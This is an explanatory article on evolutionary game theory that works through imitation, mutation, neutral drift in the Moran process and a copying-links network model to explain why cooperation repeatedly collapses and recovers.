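# Recurrent collapses and oscillations of cooperation under imitation, mutation and unequal influence in evolutionary games

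## What does it mean for cooperation to be unstable?

Evolutionary game theory is the study of populations whose members play games with one another and whose strategies become more or less common depending on how well those strategies perform. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it into biology in the 1970s. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, explain that strategies can spread genetically, when offspring inherit them from their parents and successful types have more offspring, or culturally, when individuals copy others who are doing well. The mathematics is often the same for both.

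Cooperation is behaviour that lowers a player's own payoff and benefits somebody else. Researchers usually judge whether cooperators survive by their share of the population after a long time. In quite a few models that single number is not enough, because cooperation stays near 100 per cent for thousands of steps, crashes and recovers, or because it rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Researchers call both patterns instability. In an older technical sense, a population is unstable if a rare newcomer can spread in it, whatever happens afterwards.

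### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Two cooperators each earn the reward R, and two defectors each earn the punishment P. If the choices differ, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With these values, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So both players defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If the same two players meet many times, modellers add the condition 2R > T + S, so that taking turns exploiting each other earns them less than steady cooperation.

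A common special case is the donation game, in which a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, and a defector does neither. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* describes this game as a prisoner's dilemma whenever b > c > 0. Defecting saves a player exactly c, whatever the other player does.

Models with players on a grid or network mostly use an even simpler game, from a 1992 paper by Martin Nowak and Robert May. Mutual cooperation pays 1, a defector facing a cooperator earns b, and everything else pays 0. This doesn't strictly meet the definition of a prisoner's dilemma, which requires P to be greater than S, because a player facing a defector gets 0 either way. *Steering cooperation* (2024) therefore calls it a "weak or boundary game". It is still used, for example in *Dynamic analysis of weak prisoner's dilemma game*, with b between 1 and 2. In this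 literature, b on its own usually means the temptation in the grid game, while the ratio b/c refers to the donation game.

The snowdrift game resembles the prisoner's dilemma but leads to different behaviour. Two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. If either shovels, both get home; if both shovel, they split the work; if neither does, they stay stuck. Each driver still does best by letting the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than spending the night in the car. This reverses the order of the bottom two payoffs, giving T > R > S > P.

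| Game | Both cooperate (R) | Cooperator facing defector (S) | Defector facing cooperator (T) | Both defect (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, Axelrod's numbers | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Donation game (b is a benefit) | b − c | −c | b | 0 |
| Simplified spatial game (b is the temptation) | 1 | 0 | b | 0 |
| Snowdrift game, example numbers | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Because of the swap, a lone cooperator among defectors earns more than they do, so cooperation can survive without any special help. In *Instability in Evolutionary Games*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2012) tried to isolate what makes cooperation unstable. They ran their main simulations on the snowdrift game and report qualitatively similar instability in the prisoner's dilemma. The two games don't always behave alike, though. In *Emergence of cooperation induced by preferential learning*, where players preferred to copy well-connected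 neighbours, the snowdrift game showed occasional sudden drops in cooperation, while the prisoner's dilemma showed sudden rises.

### Copying, mutation and influence

Players in these models usually imitate others rather than reason about the game. A player looks at another player, called the role model, and may adopt that player's strategy. The models differ in how the role model is chosen.

- Under random copying each has a one-in-three chance, and the payoffs make no difference at all.
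- Under payoff-proportional copying the chances are 60, 30 and 10 per cent.
- Under "copy the best neighbour" the player who earned 6 is the role model every time, provided that 6 beats the copier's own payoff.

One of the other imitation rules is pairwise comparison, in which a player meets one random role model and switches to the role model's strategy with a probability that rises with the gap between their payoffs.

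The rule players use to update their strategies affects whether spatial structure helps cooperation. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, compared two rules on a grid where everyone has eight neighbours. When players copied the best neighbour, the grid helped cooperation up to a temptation of about 1.7. When players compared themselves with one random neighbour and switched in proportion to the payoff gap, it helped only up to about 1.15. An earlier dispute over whether spatial structure is good or bad for cooperation arose largely because the two sides had used different rules.

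Payoff-proportional copying also requires non-negative payoffs, because a probability cannot be negative. In the donation game, an exploited cooperator earns −c, so modellers add a constant to everyone's payoff. This reduces the effect of payoff differences on who is copied.

The second ingredient is mutation, which happens when a player, by error or experiment, takes a strategy other than the one it meant to copy. The mutation rate, μ, is a small probability that papers define in different ways. With two strategies, it is normally the chance of ending up with the opposite one. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (Bladon, Galla and McKane, 2010) has three strategies and defines the rate as the chance of mutating into each particular alternative, so a rate of 0.01 in its model means a 2 per cent chance of mutating at all. Mutation can bring back a strategy that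 nobody plays any more. Without mutation, that strategy would be lost permanently, because players can only copy strategies that someone still uses.

The third ingredient is unequal influence. In many models, if one player can copy a second, the second can just as easily copy the first. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with dynamic preferential selection* instead gives each pair two weights, which may differ. A_ij is the impact of player j on player i, and A_ji is the reverse. An extreme case is the influential node, a player whom many others observe and copy but who observes only a few. In *Dynamic instabilities induced by asymmetric influence*, Kim, Trusina and colleagues put one such player into a network and found sudden breakdowns of cooperation. An influential node differs from a hub, which has far more connections than most players but may well observe as many players as observe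 it.

### Two models of a changing population

The Moran process models a finite population of N players, replacing one at a time. At each step, one player reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring plays the same strategy. Traulsen and Hauert compare this to a roulette wheel on which fitter players have wider fields. A player picked at random then leaves, so the population stays at N. Fitness combines a constant baseline with the payoff from the game, and the weight on the payoff is the intensity of selection. At zero intensity, the game has no effect and the population drifts at random. In the cultural version, a newcomer picks a role model and copies its strategy, and another player leaves.

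In a population of five cooperators with fitness 1 and five defectors with fitness 2, the total fitness is 15, so the parent is a cooperator with probability 5/15, or 1/3. The player who leaves is a defector with probability 1/2. The number of cooperators therefore rises with probability 1/6, falls with probability 1/3, and otherwise stays the same. Defectors are twice as likely to gain a player as to lose one. If defectors always had twice the fitness of cooperators, a single cooperator among nine defectors would take over the whole population, an event called fixation, with probability 1/1,023. With equal fitness, the probability would be 1/N, or 1/10 here.

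The replicator equation describes what happens when the population is so large that luck averages out. A strategy whose payoff is above the population average becomes more common, one whose payoff is below it becomes rarer, and the speed depends on the gap. For cooperators and defectors, with x the share of cooperators and π_C and π_D the average payoffs of the two types, it comes down to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D).

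Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, points out that the same equation models both natural selection and the imitation of successful opponents. Roca and colleagues list its assumptions: an infinite population, random meetings (the "well-mixed" assumption), no mutation, and change in direct proportion to payoff differences.

### Why defection takes over, and stays

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player meets a cooperator with probability x, so the payoff gap π_C − π_D in that equation equals x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P). Since T > R and P > S, both terms are negative for every mixture of the two types. Cooperation therefore shrinks towards zero from any starting point that includes some defectors.

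In the donation game the gap is −c. The size of the benefit doesn't affect it, because cooperators and defectors are equally likely to receive the benefit. With c equal to 1, cooperation falls from 99 per cent to 1 per cent in about 9.2 units of time. In the simplified spatial game, played in a well-mixed population, the gap is −(b − 1)x. This gap shrinks as cooperators become rare, so the last stretch of the decline is much slower, but cooperation still dies out. The snowdrift game is the exception, settling at one third cooperators with the payoffs in the table.

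The population cannot oscillate here, because its state is a single number, x, and for each value of x the equation gives only one direction of change. A population that falls past 40 per cent cannot later rise past it. Adding mutation at a constant rate shifts the resting point, but the same argument holds.

Cooperation also tends to decline in finite populations. According to *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, a well-mixed population playing the prisoner's dilemma is more likely to lose a cooperator than to gain one, whatever its current mix of cooperators and defectors, so cooperation will most probably die out. Without mutation, it cannot return once it has died out.

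So recurrence needs something else, such as chance combined with mutation, a network, or a third strategy. A third strategy is not enough by itself. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2014) cites a general theorem that no replicator equation with three strategies can have an isolated, self-sustaining cycle, whatever the payoffs. Such cycles become possible in the replicator-mutator equation, which adds mutation.

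### Patterns over time

"Recurrent collapse" covers several different things. The series below are invented. Each gives the percentage of cooperators at ten equally spaced moments.

| Pattern | Cooperators (%) | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | 99, 100, 98, 2, 0, 1, 97, 100, 3, 0 | Irregular jumps between two extremes, little time in between |
| Breakdown with recovery | 88, 90, 89, 25, 38, 54, 71, 86, 89, 88 | One normal level, a sudden fall, a return to it |
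| Steps between quasi-stable states | 82, 81, 82, 54, 55, 54, 55, 70, 71, 70 | Several long-lasting levels, with a single mutation setting off each move |
| Limit cycle | 20, 45, 70, 45, 20, 45, 70, 45, 20, 45 | Fixed size and period, no noise needed |
| Quasi-cycle | 50, 58, 49, 43, 52, 61, 47, 38, 51, 55 | A rough rhythm of uneven size around a steady level |
| One-way collapse | 88, 90, 89, 60, 21, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | No return |

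Yang and colleagues saw switching when newcomers copied at random. When newcomers preferred successful role models, cooperators dominated most of the time and defectors spread only briefly, which is closer to breakdown with recovery. Kim and colleagues found that cooperation breaks down suddenly and recovers more slowly, which explains the lopsided shape of the second series. *Prisoners' dilemma in real-world acquaintance networks* reports both steps and short spikes.

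The two kinds of cycle are the easiest to confuse, because a limit cycle in a finite population is noisy too. Without the noise, a limit cycle would continue and nearby paths would approach it, while a quasi-cycle would die away. The point a quasi-cycle circles is stable, and only chance events keep knocking the population off it. Enlarging the population can therefore help tell them apart. Bladon and colleagues show that the size of a quasi-cycle is proportional to 1/√N, so going from 1,000 players to 100,000 shrinks the swings tenfold, while a limit cycle stays about the same size.

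Averaging across populations can hide all of these patterns. If two populations switch between cooperation and defection, and one is currently all cooperators while the other is all defectors, their mean is 50 per cent cooperation, a level at which neither spends much time. Looking at a single run is safer, but the run has to be long. In the first series, cooperation would seem stable from the first three readings alone.

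One-way collapse also happens in models where cooperation normally does well. *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks* took populations that had settled into a quasi-stable state, flipped the strategy of a few players, and allowed 6,000 time steps for recovery. When players copied the best neighbour, one run in ten did not recover in that time, in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. Whether such a collapse is permanent depends on mutation. Without it, a population of pure defectors stays that way forever. If mutation can produce either strategy at any time, a finite population will eventually cooperate again, but this may take far longer than any simulation runs, so whether a collapse appears one-way or recurrent depends partly on how long the population is observed.

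### Stability against invaders

In the older sense of the word, which comes from Maynard Smith, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population in which everyone plays it can resist a small group of mutants playing something else. Defection is stable in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma because a lone cooperator among defectors earns S, which is less than the P they earn. Cooperation is not stable, since a lone defector among cooperators earns T, which is more than their R.

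Cooperation is therefore unstable in this sense in every one-shot prisoner's dilemma, including the two-strategy case in which cooperation disappears once and never returns. Instability here means that defectors can invade when they are rare, which leaves open how far cooperation then falls, how fast, and whether it recovers. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, call evolutionary stability a static concept because one can check it without working out how the population changes over time. They add that analysing equilibria alone is generally not enough to understand long-run behaviour.

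A strategy can be stable in one sense and unstable in the other. Defection is evolutionarily stable in the prisoner's dilemma, yet a population that switches between cooperation and defection repeatedly abandons it. The textbook definition of evolutionary stability assumes an infinite population, where a few mutants cannot spread by chance. In a finite population they can, and *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* notes that a strategy that meets the textbook definition is then not necessarily stable.

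## Can copying and random switching alone make cooperation collapse?

Copying and random switching alone can make cooperation collapse if the population is small and mutation is rare. Yang and colleagues modeled this using a Moran process with mutation, setting the intensity of selection to zero so that payoffs have no effect and the population changes only by chance. At each time step, a newcomer picks a random role model, copies its strategy with probability 1 − μ and takes the opposite one with probability μ. One of the N older players, chosen at random, then leaves.

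Yang and colleagues saw the switching in a simulation of 100 players with μ = 0.0001, which started with 50 cooperators and 50 defectors and ran for 10 million steps.

### Why the population gets stuck at the extremes

The number of cooperators, k, goes up by one when the newcomer cooperates and a defector leaves. It goes down by one when the newcomer defects and a cooperator leaves. The probabilities per step are

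up(k) = [(1 − μ)k + μ(N − k)] (N − k)/N²

down(k) = [(1 − μ)(N − k) + μk] k/N².

Subtracting the second from the first gives the average change per step, μ(1 − 2k/N). This is positive when cooperators are in the minority and negative when they are in the majority, so on average the population moves towards an even split. This tendency comes entirely from mutation, because copying adds a cooperator exactly as often as it removes one.

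The population still ends up at the extremes because its make-up affects how fast it changes. With 50 cooperators among 100 players, k changes in half of all steps. With one cooperator it changes in about 2 per cent of steps, and with none it changes only when a mutant appears, once in 10,000 steps. So the population wanders quickly through the mixtures until it becomes uniform, which takes roughly 7,000 steps from an even split, and then it stays uniform for a long time.

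The same mechanism appears outside game theory. Biancalani, Dyson and McKane (2013), in *Noise-Induced Bistable States and Their Mean Switching Time in Foraging Colonies*, modelled ants choosing between two identical food sources. The ants recruit one another and occasionally change source on their own, and most of the colony feeds at one source for a while before switching to the other. Noise creates these two states as well as moving the colony between them, whereas in the usual account the states would exist without it. Worsfold, Ryan and Morris (2026), in *Noise-induced manifolds*, describe the general condition, which is that copying that favours neither type has no average effect but still produces noise, and this noise vanishes once everyone agrees.

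Neither extreme is an equilibrium in the ordinary sense. *Schrödinger's ants* (2020), which analyses a version of the economist Alan Kirman's ant model, rejects the label "multiple equilibria" because the colony always revisits every state and never settles in one.

### How much time the population spends in each mixture

Since k changes by at most one per step, over a long run the population must move from k to k + 1 as often as it moves back. If p(k) is the share of time with k cooperators, then

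p(k) × up(k) = p(k + 1) × down(k + 1).

When μ is very small, mutation hardly matters as long as both types are present, and both probabilities are close to k(N − k)/N². The balance then requires p(k) × k(N − k) to be the same for every mixture, so

p(n) is proportional to 1/[n(N − n)], for n from 1 to N − 1.

With 100 players, the population has exactly one cooperator about 25 times as often as it has exactly 50. The mutation rate does not appear in this formula. It affects the total time the population spends in mixtures, but not how that time is divided among them.

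To include the uniform states, consider a population of defectors. It can gain a cooperator only by mutation, so up(0) = μ, and the balance between zero cooperators and one gives p(1) = p(0) × μN²/(N − 1). The same reasoning extends to p(n) = p(0) × μN²/[n(N − n)]. The two uniform states are equally common, and all the shares must add up to 1, which gives

p(0) + p(N) = 1/(1 + μNH), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1).

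For N = 100, H is about 5.18. With μ = 0.0001, the formula gives 1/1.052, so the population is uniform about 95 per cent of the time, half of that with everyone cooperating and half with everyone defecting. It has between 11 and 89 cooperators only about 2 per cent of the time.

### How often cooperation collapses

In a population of cooperators, a defector appears with probability μ per step, or once in 10,000 steps here. With no selection, each player's strategy is equally likely to be the one that everybody eventually plays, so a single mutant takes over with probability 1/N. Multiplying the two gives a collapse rate of μ/N, or one in a million steps. The same calculation applies to a cooperator among defectors, so recovery takes as long on average as collapse. A run of 10 million steps should contain about ten switches.

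Most mutants therefore die out. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) gives the average time until a neutral mutant's strategy either dies out or takes over. Adjusted for the speed of this model, that average is NH steps, or about 518. One such episode about every 10,000 steps accounts for the 5 per cent of time that the population is mixed.

The rare successful takeovers are slower. Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, derive an average duration of N(N − 1) steps, or 9,900 here. That is about 1 per cent of the million-step wait, so a collapse looks almost vertical on a graph of the whole run.

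The estimate of a million steps assumes that each mutant's type either takes over or dies out before the next mutant appears. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, give the condition for this as μ much smaller than 1/N². The example does not meet it, since μ and 1/N² are both 0.0001, and on average about one more mutation occurs during a successful takeover. Houchmandzadeh and Vallade (2015), in *Exact results for a noise-induced bistable system*, solved the same process exactly. They found that for small μ the mean time from one uniform state to the other is close to N/μ + 2N(N − 1), which is 1.02 million steps here, so the simple estimate is only 2 per cent too low.

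*The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (2010) notes that the wait for a successful mutant is 1/μ generations of N steps each, whatever the population size N. A larger population produces more mutants per generation, but each has a proportionally smaller chance of taking over. The takeover itself lasts longer in a larger population, and *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* (2012) puts it at N − 1 generations. Once N reaches roughly 1/μ, takeovers last about as long as the wait between them, and there are no longer any distinct switches.

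### The critical mutation rate

The exact threshold follows from comparing the two sides of the balance equation. Subtracting one probability from the other gives

up(k) − down(k + 1) = (N − 1 − 2k) [μ(N + 2) − 1]/N².

The second bracket is zero when μ = 1/(N + 2). The two probabilities are then equal for every k, so every number of cooperators from 0 to N is equally likely. If μ is lower, p(k) falls from the extremes towards the middle, and the most common states are those with 0 or N cooperators. If μ is higher, p(k) rises towards the middle, and near-even mixtures are the most common.

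In *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006) derived the same critical rate, 1/(2 + N), for the neutral Moran process with mutation, six years before Yang and colleagues. The paper treats the share of cooperators as a continuous quantity with an average drift and random noise. Its method also gives a critical rate of 1/(d + N) for d strategies, where the rate is the chance of mutating into each particular alternative. Biancalani and colleagues express the same condition as a critical population size, 1/μ − 2.

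The balance equation makes the distribution exactly flat for every N, whereas Traulsen and colleagues write that it is strictly flat only as N goes to infinity, because it dipped slightly towards the extremes in their simulations. Rounding the critical rate may explain the dip. They give the rate for their 100 players as about 0.01, but the exact value is 1/102, or about 0.0098. At a rate of exactly 0.01, each uniform state is about 7 per cent less common than an even split.

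The table applies Houchmandzadeh and Vallade's exact distribution to 100 players.

| μ | Mutants per generation | Time in a uniform state | Most common compositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 95% | All cooperators, all defectors |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 61% | All cooperators, all defectors |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 11% | All cooperators, all defectors |
| 1/102 | 0.98 | 2% | All equally common |
| 0.1 | 10 | Almost none | Around 50 cooperators |

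Keeping μ below the critical rate is therefore not enough to produce the clean switching in the simulation. At μ = 0.005 the uniform states are still the most common compositions, but the population is mixed almost 90 per cent of the time. It is uniform more than half the time only when μ is below about 0.0014, a seventh of the critical rate.

### Why the effect vanishes in an infinite population

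In a very large population the random gains and losses from copying average out. With 100 players at an even split, chance typically moves the share of cooperators by about 7 percentage points in a generation. With a million players it moves the share by about 0.07 points. The pull of mutation towards the middle does not shrink in this way, because each newcomer mutates with the same probability however many players there are. In the infinite limit only the pull remains. With x as the share of cooperators and time in generations,

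dx/dt = μ(1 − 2x),

and the population settles at 50 per cent cooperators from any starting point.

The critical rate leads to the same conclusion, because it falls below any given μ once the population is large enough. For μ = 0.0001, this happens above 9,998 players. With a million players and the same μ, the share of cooperators would usually stay within about 4 points of 50 per cent, and nobody would see a collapse. Switching continues in larger populations only if mutation becomes proportionally rarer, so that the population still gets far less than one mutant per generation.

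Chance in who is copied and who leaves would carry the population to a uniform state even without mutation. Mutation lets the population leave that state again, so takeovers recur. Traulsen and colleagues therefore describe its role more accurately when they say that mutations are "not a source of fluctuations" and only mix the types. Yang and colleagues write that mutation causes the instability.

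### Is this an instability of cooperation?

There is no dilemma in this model. Swapping the labels "cooperator" and "defector" would change nothing, and the two strategies could just as well be two food sources. Proulx and Adler (2010), in *The standard of neutrality*, treat this as the strictest kind of neutrality, in which shuffling the labels does not alter the expected course of events. Cooperation collapses in the model, but defection collapses in the same sense and just as easily.

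The symmetry means that the average wait for cooperation to collapse equals the average wait for it to recover. Collapses and recoveries are also equally frequent, but this is true of any population that keeps switching between two extremes, since each collapse has to come before the next recovery. Payoffs very quickly make the waits unequal. For a process in which players compare payoffs in pairs, Antal and colleagues give a formula for the ratio of the two strategies' takeover chances. When mutation is rare, this is also the ratio of the times spent in the two uniform states. The table uses the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, 100 players, and one mutant every 10,000 steps.

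| Chance of switching to a defector's strategy on meeting one | Average wait for collapse (steps) | Average wait for recovery (steps) | Time all defecting ÷ time all cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (payoffs ignored) | 1 million | 1 million | 1 |
| 50.3% | 630,000 | 1.7 million | 2.8 |
| 52.6% | 100,000 | 2.7 billion | 27,000 |

A bias of less than three percentage points in each comparison makes recovery thousands of times slower. Antal and colleagues also prove that in this process a strategy that always earns less, as cooperation does in the prisoner's dilemma, is rarer on average at any mutation rate and any strength of selection. The neutral model's figure of 50 per cent cooperation is therefore much too high for most prisoner's dilemmas.

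Traulsen and colleagues found the same bias towards defection in the Moran process. They simulated a donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.25, 50 players and a mutation rate of 0.01, about half the critical value. When payoffs had very little weight, the result resembled the neutral case. When their weight rose to a fifth of total fitness, the population was most often all defectors, and the distribution had a smaller peak at full cooperation. In the snowdrift game, where payoffs favour whichever strategy is rare, the population reached a uniform state only if selection was weak and mutation rare.

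Imitation and mutation are enough to cause switching in a small population, but payoffs can determine whether a collapse lasts for a million steps or for billions. So Yang and colleagues go too far when they call imitation and mutation the "dominating reason" for the instability and the effects of payoffs "relatively insignificant".

The model is more useful as a baseline, which is how biologists and game theorists already use neutral evolution. Traulsen and Hauert judge whether selection helps a mutant by checking whether its chance of taking over exceeds 1/N. Collapses can be tested in the same way. If cooperation in a simulation with 100 players and μ = 0.0001 collapses about once in a million steps and returns just as readily, drift can explain this without exploitation, networks or influential players. An explanation based on payoffs has to account for something that drift does not produce,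 such as much more frequent collapses, a lasting advantage for one side, or switching that persists when the population grows and μ stays fixed.

The shape of a collapse can also help show whether copying and random switching alone caused it. In the neutral model a fall looks just like a rise, so the model cannot explain the sudden breakdowns and slower recoveries that Kim and colleagues saw in their network. Adding payoffs to a well-mixed population would not obviously explain this difference either. Antal and Scheuring prove that in the Moran process with two strategies, a successful takeover lasts equally long on average in both directions, whatever the game, even though payoffs make one takeover far more likely than the other. A consistent difference in speed therefore suggests another cause, such as the structure of the network.

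A match with the neutral baseline is weaker evidence than a mismatch. Proulx and Adler warn that processes involving selection can produce the same patterns as neutral ones, and then no statistical test on the pattern can tell them apart. They recommend comparing models that differ in their amount of selection and source of randomness. Yang and colleagues did some of this by adding payoff-proportional copying and network links to the neutral model.

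## Why do cooperative networks break up and form again?

A cooperative network can break up when newcomers start copying defectors, because defectors cannot maintain the dense links they inherit. It forms again when a few cooperators happen to be linked to one another and newcomers copy them, including their links. *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* (Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues, 2011) presents a model in which this cycle repeats without any outside shock. Yang and colleagues later reduced it to the neutral model of the previous section by removing the payoffs and the network. In the full model, unlike the neutral one, a collapse does not look like a recovery in reverse.

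### Copying a role model's links

Each player is a cooperator or a defector and plays the donation game with everyone it is linked to. A cooperator with i cooperating and j defecting neighbours earns i(b − c) − jc, while a defector with the same neighbours earns ib. Each step has four parts.

1. A newcomer picks a role model. Each player's chance of becoming the role model is proportional to (1 + δ) raised to the power of its payoff, where δ is the intensity of selection.
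2. The newcomer copies the role model's strategy, or mutates with probability μ.
3. It links to the role model with probability p and to each of the role model's neighbours with probability q.
4. One of the older players, chosen at random, leaves, and its links disappear.

The weights stay positive even when payoffs are negative, so the model needs no added constant. With δ = 0.01, each extra unit of payoff makes a player 1 per cent more likely to become the role model.

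Players never change their strategy or partners after arriving, whereas dissatisfied players in some later models rewire their links. A newcomer links only to its role model and that player's neighbours, so it can never connect two separate groups. But a group can split when a player who held it together leaves. A split network therefore becomes connected again only if one group grows while the others die out.

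In their standard run, Cavaliere and colleagues used N = 100, b/c = 3, p = 0.6, q = 0.85, μ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01. Most of the time, cooperators made up nearly the whole population and formed a dense network. Occasionally defectors took over and the network fell apart, but cooperators later returned and rebuilt it.

### Why defectors spread first and the network breaks up later

If c = 1 and b = 3, a cooperator with 30 cooperating neighbours has a payoff of 60 and a weight of 1.01^60, or 1.82. A defector with the same neighbours has a payoff of 90 and a weight of 2.45, so it is 35 per cent more likely to become the role model. If each had only four cooperating neighbours, the defector's advantage would be 4 per cent. Dense links raise cooperators' payoffs, but they also increase what a defector gains by not cooperating.

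The defector also lowers its neighbours' payoffs, because each cooperator linked to it loses c and gets nothing back. Newcomers who copy the defector link to many of the same cooperators and lower their payoffs further, so the invasion starts fast. In typical collapses at q = 0.75 and q = 0.9, Cavaliere and colleagues found that defectors had average weights at least as high as those of cooperators.

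The links survive this stage because newcomers copy a defector's links just as they would a cooperator's. While there are cooperators to exploit, defectors with many links also tend to earn more than defectors with few, so newcomers often copy well-connected players. Once the cooperators have gone, every payoff is zero, so having more links no longer makes a player more likely to be copied, and the network thins out.

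How far it thins out follows from the copying rule. If players have k links on average and payoffs are equal, a newcomer arrives with p + qk links on average, and the player who leaves takes away k. One in N of the newcomer's links, on average, is to the player who is about to leave, so the number of links is steady when (p + qk)(1 − 1/N) = k. This gives

k = p(N − 1)/[N − q(N − 1)].

In the standard run, any excess over an average of 3.7 links per player shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step. This proportion is smaller when q is larger. The table uses N = 100 and p = 0.6.

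| q | Average links per player when everyone defects | Steps for surplus links to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 49 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 85 |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 135 |
| 0.85 | 3.7 | 219 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 318 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 1,740 |

This agrees with the simulations, in which the delay between the spread of defectors and the break-up of the network grew with p and q. It also explains why the network has usually finished breaking up before cooperators return. With μ = 0.0001, a mutant cooperator appears only about once in 10,000 steps, and the surplus links in the standard run disappear long before then.

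A network with an average of 3.7 links per player can still be split into small, separate groups, and the copying rule cannot reconnect them. Newcomers who copy an isolated player also have a 40 per cent chance of staying isolated, because the probability of linking to the copied player, p, is 0.6.

### Why cooperators and links grow together

A lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing if it is isolated and loses c for each neighbour it has. With δ = 0.01 this disadvantage is small, so a newcomer may still pick it to imitate by chance. The newcomer will then almost certainly cooperate too, and will link to it with probability p.

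If the pair of cooperators has no links to defectors, each earns 2 and has a weight of 1.02, while defectors elsewhere have a weight of 1. A defector linked to both cooperators would earn 6 and have a weight of 1.06. So the pair does best when it has few defecting neighbours, which is likely in a network that has already broken up. Cavaliere and colleagues saw cooperators form separate clusters, with no links to defectors, during recoveries at q = 0.75 and q = 0.9.

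The growth starts slowly because a pair of cooperators has only a small advantage, but it speeds up as the group gets larger. In a fully linked group of five cooperators, each earns 8 and has a weight of 1.08. In a group of 20, each earns 38 and has a weight of 1.46. Newcomers increasingly choose members of the group, copy their strategy and inherit most of their links, which raises payoffs again. The number of cooperators and the size of the largest connected group therefore rise together, while the remaining defectors die out. Recovery was faster when p and q were larger.

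The network becomes denser when newcomers have more links than the average player, even if they have fewer than their role models. If the average is 20 links, a newcomer in the standard run reaches 20 by copying someone with about 23. In a population of cooperators, players with more links earn more and are more likely to become role models, so the average can stay far above the 3.7 links that defectors maintain.

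A defector can start earning more than the cooperators around it as soon as it arrives, while a cooperator must wait for a second cooperator before it can earn more than the defectors around it. Collapse and recovery therefore follow different patterns, which they do not under drift in a well-mixed population.

### More links, more payoff, more collapses

Cavaliere and colleagues varied p and q and ran each combination twice for 100 million steps, starting once from a population of cooperators and once from a population of defectors. The value of q mattered much more than the value of p, which made little difference unless it was close to zero, where cooperators could hardly form pairs.

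At q = 0.3, players had very few links whichever strategy was common. At q = 0.6, cooperators formed many separate groups, so a defector who took over one group could not reach the next. Switches between all cooperators and all defectors were about a hundred times rarer there than at q = 0.3 or q = 0.75. At q = 0.75 and above, cooperators built much denser networks than defectors did, which made cooperators richer and easier to invade. Near q = 1, even defectors had many links, the population behaved almost as if it were well mixed, and defection dominated.

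To compare these outcomes, they defined prosperity as the population's total payoff as a percentage of what a fully connected network of cooperators would earn. Each link a cooperator holds adds b − c to the total, because the cooperator loses c and the neighbour gains b, whether or not the neighbour cooperates. Prosperity is therefore the number of links that cooperators hold divided by the largest number possible. If all 100 players cooperate and have 30 links each, prosperity is 30/99, or about 30 per cent.

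Long-run prosperity was highest at an intermediate q, close to the value at which the population switched most often between cooperation and defection. The collapses there were short, and the measure depends on the number of links as well as on cooperation. A population that spends nine-tenths of its time as cooperators with 30 links each, and the rest as defectors, scores about 27 per cent, while one that always cooperates but has only two links per player scores 2 per cent.

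The paper's title is a little too broad. At q = 0.3 the population was also unstable, but it had too few links to be prosperous. The instability probably arises because payoffs hardly matter when players have less than one link on average, so who takes over depends more on chance. The trade-off applies from about q = 0.6, where extra links bring both higher payoffs and more collapses, until q is so high that defectors dominate. The average also gives no extra weight to bad periods, so someone who cared about the worst 10,000 steps would prefer the poorer, steadier population.

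*Aiding the resilience of cooperation through the use of network rankings* (Miles, Cavaliere and Yang, 2024) reports the same trade-off in a later model with a different way of choosing partners. Newcomers still considered the role model and its neighbours, but chose partners from an unreliable impression of each candidate's strategy and from its position in the network. For each setting, the researchers let 1,000 networks of cooperators develop for 10,000 steps and then turned one player into a defector. When newcomers favoured players with more links than average, the networks were denser and gave players higher payoffs, but fewer networks survived the defector, and those that did took longer to get rid of it.

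When newcomers favoured players with low betweenness, who lie on few of the shortest paths between others, payoffs were moderate and the risk was much lower. So the trade-off depends on how newcomers choose their partners. This support is only partly independent, because this model and the earlier one have the same core and an author in common.

### When payoffs have little weight

For very small δ, Cavaliere and colleagues could calculate when cooperators are more common than defectors on average. In a large population with rare mutation, the condition is

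b/c > (3 + 3ν + ν²)/(2ν + ν²), where ν = N(1 − q).

The calculation traces pairs of players back to a common ancestor, meaning a shared role model. A newcomer links to its role model with probability p. Each later newcomer in either line of descent keeps the link with probability q, so after n of them the two lines are still linked with probability p × qⁿ. With p = 0.6 and n = 10, this probability is 12 per cent for q = 0.85 and 54 per cent for q = 0.99.

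When q is lower, players who are still linked therefore tend to share a more recent ancestor and are more likely to have the same strategy, so cooperators give most of their benefits to other cooperators. When q is close to 1, links survive between distant relatives, and a cooperator's neighbours have nearly the same mix of strategies as the whole population.

With 100 players and q = 0.85, ν is 15 and the condition is b/c > 273/255, or about 1.07. With q = 0.99, ν is 1 and b/c must exceed 7/3, or about 2.33. The standard run has a b/c of 3, so cooperators should stay ahead until q reaches about 0.993.

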